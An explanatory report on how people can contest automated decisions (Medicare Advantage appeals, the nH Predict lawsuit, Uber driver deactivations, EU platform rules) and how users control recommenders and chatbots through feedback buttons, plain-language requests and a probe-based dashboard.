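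Many of the experts thought people need an explanation before they can contest a decision. Schmude and colleagues distinguish descriptive explanations, which describe how a system works, from normative ones, which give the reasons behind it. The normative ones are much like the explanations Vredenburgh thinks people are owed. The experts also distinguished individual challenges to one decision from collective challenges to a pattern of decisions, and court cases from other channels such as mediation or an ombudsperson.

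The experts then discussed a real model that the French benefits agency CAF uses to predict welfare fraud. It covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. When asked what a woman flagged by the system could do, one expert said "she doesn't stand a chance", because the model's indicators were biased against people like her and the system was "badly designed on purpose". Several others thought that individual explanations and challenges would achieve little until the underlying policy changed. These are the opinions of a small group recruited partly through the researchers' own networks, not findings about what happens to people who complain. If they are right, a person could lose a challenge even with a full explanation, a correct file and a fair review.

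### Rejecting the rule itself

The accounts of evidence above mostly hold organisations to their own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues do this deliberately because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, and a lender that wants borrowers who repay cannot easily dismiss proof that an applicant will repay. In their paper, "ethical" refers to any principle the organisation commits itself to, whether or not that principle is morally justified.

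The applicant with a debt to their parents could be making either of two complaints. They might say that the debt does not make them less likely to repay. They would then be judging the decision by the lender's own aim, and evidence about the repayment terms could settle the matter. Or they might accept that the debt makes them a greater risk but think that someone who needs a loan for training should get one anyway. Correcting the file or trying other models would not answer this complaint, because the applicant disagrees with the lender's aim.

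A person might also accept a decision's aim but reject its threshold. A school that punishes students for cheating has to decide how many false accusations it will accept. Even if its estimate of how likely a student is to have cheated is accurate, it can still punish an innocent student, who may reasonably think the school accepts too high a risk of doing so. Accurate predictions can also reflect past injustice. If one group has long had to pay more for credit, its members may default more often, and a model that correctly predicts this will refuse more of them. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise all of these as possible grounds for contesting a decision, but leave them outside their analysis.

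Discrimination law offers a standard that does not depend on what the lender wants. Kenji only has to show that the employer's model made a forbidden distinction, not that it predicts badly. People whose objections the law does not recognise have to persuade those who make the rule, and Alfrink and colleagues' framework gives them more opportunity to do so than the narrower definitions. Under its agonistic approach, affected people help choose the data and values, directly or through representatives, before a system makes any decisions, and those choices stay open to revision. Appeals can also involve groups, and publishing past cases would help people find others in the same position.

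But the broader definition lacks a test for when such an objection should succeed. If the true debt is 6, anyone can calculate that the score is 42 and that the lender's own rule requires approval. No comparable calculation can settle a disagreement between applicants and the lender about whether loans should go to those most likely to repay or those who most need them. Alfrink and colleagues warn that consultation can become "participation theater", in which the organisation listens and changes nothing. To prevent this, someone other than the lender would need the power to decide, or the applicants would need enough influence to make the lender reconsider.

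## Appeals and human review in practice

Some people can already appeal a refusal to someone outside the organisation that made it. About 33 million Americans get Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65, through Medicare Advantage plans run by private insurers. The insurer has to approve many costly services in advance, such as a stay in a nursing facility. If it refuses, the patient or the doctor can ask it to reconsider. If the insurer upholds its decision, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

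### Who appeals and who wins

Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals (about 470,000) and left the other 3.6 million unchallenged. About 380,000 of the appeals, or 80.7 percent, succeeded at least in part.

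These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved, so they are evidence about appeals in general rather than about any algorithm. They also don't show how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. A doctor with a strong case has more reason to do the paperwork, while a very ill patient with no one to help may let a bad refusal stand. The share of all refusals that an appeal would have overturned could be anywhere from about 9 percent (80.7 percent of 11.5 percent), if every unchallenged refusal was sound, to about 98 percent, if none of them was.

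A successful appeal does not always mean that the insurer misjudged the original request. KFF points out that the request may have lacked a document needed to justify the treatment. Similarly, the small lender could reverse a refusal because it had failed to delete a repaid debt, or because it had never seen the agreement in which the applicant's parents promised not to ask for repayment. Only the first is the lender's mistake, though the applicant waits for the loan in both cases.

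Appeal and reversal rates vary widely between insurers. In 2024, people appealed 19.9 percent of refusals by CVS Health but only 1.6 percent of those by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals. Centene reversed 95.5 percent of the refusals that people appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51.0 percent. Centene's high reversal rate benefits people who appeal, but it also raises doubts about the company's first decisions, especially since Centene refused 12.3 percent of all requests, well above the average.

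KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 percent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 percent of the refusals that people appealed. This does not show that appeals became less successful, because the 2025 figures cover only the six largest insurers, leave out urgent appeals and weight each company by its number of members. Insurers also had to publish only percentages, not counts, so one can report that no appeals succeeded without saying whether anyone appealed.

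In the 2025 data, insurers reversed 47 percent of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 percent in the marketplace plans that people buy for themselves. Neither has Medicare Advantage's automatic independent review. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that insurers review appeals more carefully when they know an outsider will see the case next. This is plausible, but the three markets differ in too many other ways for these numbers to prove it. Automatic review also requires no extra effort from the patient.

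Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires advance approval for only a few services. In 2022, people appealed 6.4 percent of its refusals and won 28.7 percent of those appeals. So a low appeal rate does not always go with a high success rate. Someone deciding whether to appeal needs the success rate for their own kind of case, but insurers do not have to publish figures by type of service.

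### The nH Predict lawsuit

In November 2023, the families of two Medicare Advantage members who had died sued UnitedHealth, the country's largest Medicare Advantage insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. The case concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In their *Amended Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that the company used the model to aggressively deny care and saved money by not having professionals review each claim. They say the model's predictions overrode the decisions of patients' own doctors, and that patients had to pay thousands of dollars or go without care.

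UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company bases coverage decisions on the government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. The company has described the tool as "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

A guide can still determine most decisions if employees have a strong reason to follow it. InsuranceNewsNet also recounts an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that managers had given clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the model projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. If the report is right, an employee who thought a patient needed another week could not recommend it without missing the target.

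The lawsuit is best known for its claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. As The Hospitalist explains, the plaintiffs base this on refusals that the insurer reversed after a medical professional had reviewed them. Like the 80.7 percent for all insurers, the figure comes from the minority of cases that someone challenged, so it doesn't measure how often the model's predictions are wrong overall. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. KFF's 11.5 percent is a share of refusals, not policyholders, but both figures are low enough that a wrong refusal usually stands.

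Refusal rates provide evidence that does not depend on who appealed. In 2024, a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it started using nH Predict and the services of naviHealth, the company behind the model. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that the Minnesota court relied on this finding in March 2026 when it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records from before the model's introduction, so that the plaintiffs could compare its policies, staff incentives and performance reviews before and after. The rise in refusals suggests that the model contributed, but the company may have changed other things at the same time.

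No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* that the remaining dispute is about whether UnitedHealth kept its contractual promises. The plaintiffs could therefore win by proving that members paid for human review and did not get it, and the court might never have to rule on the model's accuracy.

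The plaintiffs also want to calculate damages this way. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their plans because the promised review was part of the price. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On 1 September 2026, the court allowed the company to add this defence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026) and told both sides to propose new deadlines. A timetable from May had the case ready for trial in December 2027, four years after the families sued, which is too late for someone who has to leave a nursing facility within days.

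### Appeals against content moderation

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may use software to help handle the complaint, but it may not leave the decision to software alone, and qualified staff have to supervise it. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform decided to leave it up.

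A user who loses an appeal can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, an independent organisation certified by a national regulator. This costs the user little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision does not bind the platform. The user can also seek a binding ruling in court, though few people will pay a lawyer over a deleted video.

The EU platform rules give more people a first appeal than Medicare Advantage does, but leave them to do more of the work in later stages. A patient's case moves to the independent reviewer automatically, while a platform user has to find a settlement body and submit the dispute again. Content also loses value quickly. If a platform restores a post about a demonstration two months after the event, the successful appeal comes too late for the user to reach the people they wanted to reach.

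*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on automated moderation decisions that went against the user. It compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and none of them improved participants' ratings of how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision was or how much control they felt.

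The texts participants wrote help explain why. Many argued that the particular decision was wrong, but people also objected to the purpose of moderating content, the use of automation, and the system's inconsistency. A form for defending one post is poorly suited to complaints about what the platform allows in general, and participants may have sensed that nobody would act on such complaints.

The experiment measured perceptions, so it does not show whether appeals correct mistakes. A person whose post is restored may still resent the platform, and users could be satisfied for a while with a politely worded appeals form even if nobody reads what they submit.

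### The Uber case

According to the Dutch data protection authority, between 2018 and 2022 the ride-hailing company Uber used software to monitor how drivers drove and how customers rated them. The software temporarily deactivated accounts when it suspected fraud, for example because a driver seemed to have taken a detour to raise the fare or accepted a trip without meaning to complete it. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. Drivers who lost access to the app immediately lost their income from it. Uber partly disputes this account.

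The regulator's case began in France, where a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, collected complaints from 171 Uber drivers and took them to the data protection authority, CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines from the same complaint, one of 10 million euros in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and one of 290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU.

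Four other drivers, from Britain and Portugal, went to court in Amsterdam after Uber permanently deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required the team to consider facts beyond the software's output. A lower court accepted this as human involvement.

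The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, holding that for three of the four drivers the review had not been "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as solely automated. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release by the group that brought the case, quotes some of the court's reasons. The staff worked remotely in Krakow, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.

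The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. Uber had also told the driver what behaviour had led to the decision, while its messages to the other three gave no specifics. The interview does not prove that the reviewer listened, but it gave the reviewer a chance to learn something from the driver that the software had not recorded, which was impossible in the other three cases.

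The court also ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the three drivers and rejected its argument that trade secrets justified saying nothing. In October 2023, a lower court found that Uber still had not complied for two of them and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of non-compliance. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, says that Uber had supplied more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the software's part in the decision.

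In August 2026, the Dutch authority ruled on the French complaint and fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for making fully automated decisions about drivers and telling them too little about it. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine was about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025; the law allows up to 4 percent. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have looked at these decisions first. The authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

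Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. It also says that few drivers were affected and that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

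The dispute is partly about whether anyone looked at the permanent deactivations for low ratings. The number of drivers affected bears on how large the fine should be, but it does not justify how any of the 126 was treated, and it leaves out the temporary suspensions. A few days without work may seem brief to a company but could cause a driver to miss a rent payment. Uber has appealed, and there was no final ruling as of 8 October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

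The court ruling and the fine concern different failures. The regulator found that no person took part in the decisions. In the court case, Uber could name the team that took part but could not convince the judges that the team's work had affected the decisions. A company that responds to the fine by adding a person who just clicks "confirm" would still have the problem the court identified.

The fine came six years after the complaint, and it does not compensate anyone. PersonalData.io, a group that helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing a separate suit for compensation. WIE International has brought another collective action over the software that sets drivers' pay and allocates trips. The software makes these decisions for every ride, so nobody could hold a hearing for each one, and if they are unfair, drivers need to challenge the rule behind them together.

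### Whether reviewers depart from the machine

Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that to oversee a system effectively, a person needs enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Uber's reviewers may have had the power, but the court could not tell what they knew. The reported target at UnitedHealth would affect employees' intentions, because an employee judged on matching the prediction has a reason not to look for its mistakes.

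People can easily underestimate how much a reviewer depends on access to information. Suppose the small lender asks an employee to review the applicant with 36 points and shows her only the score and the threshold. She can only check that 36 is less than 40. If she can see the applicant's bank statements, she may notice that the real debt is 6 instead of 8. If she can also call the applicant, she may learn about the loan from the parents, which no document in the file describes.

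Even a reviewer with all the information may follow the system too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists of every level of experience got about 80 percent of the cases right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got only about 20 percent right and the very experienced about 45 percent.

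Results in public offices have been similar to those in the laboratory. Poland used to sort unemployed people into three groups by computer, and the group determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the computer's choice, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They may have agreed with the computer in nearly every case, but they were also short of time and had to give reasons only when they changed its choice, much like the counsellors in the Austrian system.

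Other experiments found less deference. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three from the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. Participants did not follow a prediction more closely when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This does not rule out excessive deference, because people can defer too much to both. In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. The civil servants did not show this pattern. However, they took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had wrongly marked families as benefit cheats, which gave them good reason to be careful.

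An organisation can test whether its reviews catch errors by planting errors in some files, as an auditor could do to test appeals. How often reviewers change a decision doesn't show this. Suppose 10 of the small lender's 100 refusals were based on files containing errors. A reviewer who reverses 10 refusals may have found those ten, or may have picked ten sympathetic applicants and missed every error.

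### Green's objection to human oversight

Many laws and policies respond to the risk of automated mistakes by requiring that a person oversee the system. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that they make matters worse. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Policies let governments use risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
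2. The evidence indicates that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, such as telling good recommendations from bad ones.
3. The oversight therefore does not remove the risks.
4. Because it appears to, governments adopt algorithms that they otherwise could not have defended.
5. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the desk and not on those who built or bought the system.

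Green would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The fourth step separates this argument from the ordinary complaint that reviewers make mistakes. A weak safeguard is usually better than none, and adding a tired reviewer to a system need not do any harm. But if the system exists because it has a reviewer, removing the reviewer would mean removing the system, and people might be better off without both. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because nobody can observe what a government would have done under a different policy.

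In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers fail and argues that the law should treat them with the same distrust that democracies apply to other people in power. Overseers would, for example, decide in groups, serve for limited periods and have to give reasons that others can check. These rules improve reviews without assuming that reviewers are reliable. They are also expensive, and a lender that refuses thousands of small loans a week could apply them to only a sample of cases.

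Another reply is that Green's evidence mainly concerns people who monitor a system's recommendations as they come in. Someone who hears an appeal has a different task, because the appeal singles out one case and usually brings new evidence, such as a doctor's letter or a receipt. A reviewer who would never have doubted the recorded debt of 8,000 euros can hardly miss the problem once the applicant submits proof of repayment. The high reversal rates in Medicare Advantage show that organisations do change decisions when someone objects, but they don't show whether those changes are correct.

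This reply is a stronger defense of appeals than of routine oversight, but it is limited even there, because reviewers see new evidence only from people who appeal. In Medicare Advantage, nearly nine in ten refusals go unchallenged. Green's proposal would do more for people who don't appeal, because an agency that has to justify a system in advance may decide not to use it, or may fix an error before it affects anyone. But approving a system in advance would not correct a mistake in one applicant's file, so a good institution would still need someone to hear appeals.

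### Human review in British and Colorado law

Laws differ on whether a person must be involved before a decision or only after someone complains. Until February 2026, the United Kingdom shared the GDPR's general ban on solely automated decisions with serious effects. A looser rule under its Data (Use and Access) Act then took effect. Organisations may now generally make such decisions by software alone if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and have a person intervene. The old restrictions still largely apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

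Under the British rules, a company like Uber could more easily let software suspend a driver and have a person review the suspension later if the driver objects. This makes people more dependent on appeals for most decisions, so they need to know they can appeal and have the energy to do it. Worker Info Exchange warned in a 2023 press release that an earlier bill would strip British workers of the protections the drivers had just won in Amsterdam. That bill lapsed, but the new act makes a similar change.

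The act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The safeguards apply only to decisions that meet this definition, so if a person was meaningfully involved from the start, the driver has no right under these provisions to a second human review. An organisation therefore has a reason to describe its reviewers' work as meaningful whether it is or not. The same incentive exists under the GDPR, so the Amsterdam ruling on symbolic review matters beyond Uber.

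Colorado's 2024 artificial intelligence act, in its original form, covered important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and insurance, whenever an AI system was a substantial factor in them, so adding a human to sign off would not have taken a decision outside the law. A person who received an unfavourable decision would have been entitled to the principal reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review "if technically feasible". Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it had taken effect, and continued to argue about its terms.

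The Colorado text has its own weakness in the words "if technically feasible". A company can nearly always find a person to read a file, but that person may be unable to work out why a large model gave the score it did, and the company could try to use this as an excuse. The excuse would be a poor one for most appeals. The employee with the bank statement, for example, can see that the debt is wrong without understanding the lender's model.

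Neither law would have set a standard for the quality of reviews. A regulator could require organisations to publish how many people appeal, how many succeed, how long appeals take, and how often reviewers catch errors planted to test them. Medicare Advantage insurers already report the first two figures, but less is publicly known about appeals at most lenders.

### What people want from a review

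Not everyone subject to automated decisions puts human involvement first. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people judged loan decisions that came with or without an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations made people think the lender had informed them more fairly, and a way to contest the decision made them think the procedure was fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either perception.

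This result fits the evidence on reviewers fairly well. An applicant gains little from hearing that an employee reviewed the file, and more from being able to tell that employee something. The result differs from the Facebook experiment, where appeals did not help. This may be because a loan applicant can point to an income and a debt, while a Facebook user often disputes what the platform should allow. Both studies measured only opinions about a procedure.

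The participants also had conflicting wishes. They wanted to understand the decision without reading too much, and some wanted a person involved although that would make the decision slower. They also wanted the lender to consider personal circumstances while treating everyone by the same procedure. The applicant who owes money to their parents would welcome a reviewer who can make an exception, but an applicant with the same score and a bank loan might ask why they didn't get an exception too.

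## User control: settings, feedback and steering

User control is the ability to change how a system behaves towards oneself through settings, feedback or instructions. People exercise it before or while the system acts, whereas they contest a decision afterwards. The applicant who owes money to their parents has to convince the lender that the refusal was wrong, but someone who is tired of betting videos can simply tell the app to stop showing them, even if it correctly predicted that they would watch.

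User control usually affects only the user's own experience, as when someone blocks betting videos from their feed. By contrast, a successful complaint about a lender's rule can reopen other people's refused applications. But some user settings do affect others. A doctor who sets a diagnostic aid to flag fewer cases changes what happens to patients.

Some actions influence a feed without counting as user control. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) counts buttons such as "see less" and settings such as a chronological feed as controls, but not likes, which are partly a message to other people. Raees and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires users to know that they are interacting with the system, start the interaction themselves and understand its effect. TikTok has told people that the best way to curate their feed is to "simply use and enjoy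 the app", but watching a video to the end, one of the main things that shape the feed, fails this test.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

In 2022, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published an experiment on whether YouTube's controls work. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos, and Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, while in a control group it sent nothing.

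Mozilla then compared the videos people had rejected with those YouTube recommended later. Research assistants judged about 40,000 such pairs and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
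| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These percentages come from pairs that Mozilla selected as likely to be similar. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, only about 2.3 percent of all pairs in the control group were bad. If the same reductions applied to all pairs, 23 bad recommendations per 1,000 would fall to about 13 with the best signal and about 20 with "Not interested".

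The assistants judged how similar videos were, but a user who rejects one Fox News clip might be happy to see another. "Don't recommend channel" is easier to assess because its meaning is plain. Videos from the rejected channel made up about 0.4 percent of later recommendations in the control group and still 0.1 percent after people had used this button. Some participants may have gone back to the channel, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case. Mozilla recommended labelling buttons with what they do, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", so that users can tell when one has failed.

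### "Not Interested" on TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's mobile app with simulated accounts. They trained an account to show interest in a topic, then copied its viewing history onto several new accounts. Because the new accounts started with the same history, they could trace later differences between the feeds to what each account did next.

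In a first test by Kaplan and colleagues, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking. The researchers then ran fifteen longer experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, the "Not Interested" button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did.

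In the first test, pressing "Not Interested" on TikTok removed about 70 percent of the cooking videos compared with skipping them, far more than the 11 percent for YouTube's button of the same name. The tests covered different platforms and years, and the buttons were also used differently. The simulated accounts pressed the button on every cooking video they were shown, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed theirs when they chose to. The TikTok button may therefore work well only for very persistent users.

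Its effect could also wear off. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped signalling disinterest and began watching the topic again. In all five cooking experiments, four of the five on fitness and two of the five on betting, those that had only skipped then saw significantly more of the topic than matching accounts that went on skipping. This also happened, though less often, to accounts that had used the button.

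The feed was responding to what the user watched, which suits someone who has rediscovered cooking. But a person trying to give up gambling may watch a few betting videos on a bad evening and still want the app to keep applying their earlier choice. A feed that learns mainly from viewing cannot distinguish between these two cases.

Simulated accounts don't behave much like people, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that findings from audits that use them are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date. The percentages may already have changed, but what people ask for and what they watch will still conflict wherever a feed learns from both.

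### Settings that last and requests in plain language

A setting that stays in force until the user changes it would protect the gambler's earlier choice better. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose such a feed easily and to keep their choice when they reopened the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps kept switching people back to the profiled feed.

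However, someone who uses this option to avoid suggestions about betting also loses personalised suggestions about everything else. Platforms have begun to add finer controls. In December 2025, Instagram introduced a page that lists a user's inferred interests in short videos and lets the user ask for more or less of each topic.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe how a recommender could follow any request written in ordinary language. Most recommenders rank items by a weighted sum of predictions, such as how likely the user is to like or share each one. CTRL-Rec adds a term for the request:

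score = Σ wₖ × fₖ(u, i) + w × v(u, i, r)

Here u is the user, i the item and r the request. Each fₖ is one of the usual predictions, and wₖ is its weight. The term v estimates how satisfied this user would be with the item, given the request.

Suppose a user asks for history. The usual predictions add up to 0.8 for a betting video and 0.5 for a history documentary, while v is 0 for the betting video and 1 for the documentary. If the weight w is 0.2, the betting video still ranks higher, by 0.8 to 0.7. If w is 0.4, the documentary ranks higher, by 0.9 to 0.8. The platform would normally choose w, so it could accept every request but set w so low that most requests make no difference. Carroll and colleagues point out that it could also let users set w.

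A language model could estimate v directly, but a platform cannot run one on billions of items for every request, so the researchers had one rate 220,000 examples of requests and films, then trained a much faster model to imitate the ratings. In a trial with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and more satisfied than with the usual filters, and did not engage less with the recommendations.

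People also have to know what to ask for. Someone who types "no politics" may not realise this could hide news about their children's school. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an interactive interview to ask people about such gaps before building them a feed on the social network Bluesky. Participants significantly preferred these feeds to ones built from their unaided descriptions.

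Users' requests accumulate, and an old one can keep hiding content after the user has forgotten it. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a log in which users can edit past instructions and adjust how strongly each one applies. *PILOT* (2025), which tested a feed-building system on Bluesky, supports a similar approach. Participants used quick reactions to steer while browsing and written rules for more deliberate choices, but they needed to inspect what the system had recorded to correct it.

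### How little control people will settle for

A feeling of control, like the one the Letterboxd users reported, can come from a setting that doesn't work. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues showed this in *The Illusion of Control* (2018), the experiment behind Adenuga and Dodge's remarks on dummy controls. People browsing a Twitter feed were more satisfied with it when they had a slider for how popular the posts should be, even if the slider only shuffled the posts.

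The placebo effect may be much smaller than it first appeared. The 2018 experiment found that a dummy slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 762 American adults in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. Participants browsed for one minute with a working slider, a dummy slider, another button or no setting, and the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

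One possible reason is that the original feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a dummy slider had the real benefit of bringing up new posts. The later feed scrolled endlessly, so people could find more posts without the slider.

People who used the dummy slider still felt slightly more in control. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using it raised the chance of a high control rating from 8 to 12 percent, and the working slider had no clearly greater effect. People apparently could not tell within a minute whether a slider was sorting posts or shuffling them.

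Even a very small working control can make people more willing to use a model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well school students had done in a mathematics test. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, and earned more for greater accuracy. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent chose the model when they had to use its predictions unchanged, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

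In a second experiment with 816 people, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When participants could not change the forecasts, 47 percent chose to use the model. That rose to 71 percent when they could change them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent when the limit was 2. Participants wanted some control but seemed to care little how much. Those who could adjust the forecasts also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model and it was usually better than their own judgement.

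That is a good outcome for someone making forecasts, but less reassuring for a person whose case depends on the adjustment. If the small lender let its loan officers change any score by up to 2 points, the officers might become happier with the model, but the applicant with 36 points could reach only 38 and would still be refused.

### Correcting a chatbot's guess about its user

Chatbot users can give instructions without knowing what the chatbot has inferred about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that displays some of these inferences and lets users change them. The interface works with LLaMa2Chat-13B, a language model whose inner workings can be inspected.

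As the model reads a conversation, each of its layers represents every token as a list of 5,120 numbers. The researchers looked for information about the user in these lists with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers and turn it into a probability:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of numbers, θ holds the probe's weights, and σ converts any sum into a value between 0 and 1. To find the weights, the researchers needed conversations with users whose details they knew, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations while playing people of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. They then added the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained the probes on the model's state at that point. On conversations held back for testing, the best probes were right 94 to 98 percent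 of the time.

To change the model's assumption, the software adds a multiple of a probe's weights to the state. Suppose the state had only two numbers, 1 and −2, and the probe for "female" had weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27 percent. Adding three times the weights changes the state to 2.8 and 0.4, which raises the weighted sum to 2 and the probability to 88 percent. The rest of the network then computes the answer from the altered numbers.

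Chen and colleagues tested this on 30 questions for each attribute, using GPT-4 to judge whether the answers changed in the expected direction. The answers did so in 93 to 100 percent of cases, but only after the researchers trained a second set of probes for steering. The probes that read the attributes best were somewhat worse at changing them, so the dashboard uses one set for its display and the other for steering. If the answer changes when a user corrects their gender, the model's behaviour depends on something connected with gender, but this doesn't prove that the displayed figure produced the original answer.

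Some effects were hard to foresee. The chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, then used the dashboard to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent).

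The chatbot's guess about a user could be wrong and still accurately explain its answers. One man saw that it had classified him as a woman, which fitted its repeated suggestions of dresses. With an ordinary chatbot he would have had to infer this from the suggestions, but here he could correct it with a click. Several participants preferred this to typing out a description of themselves.

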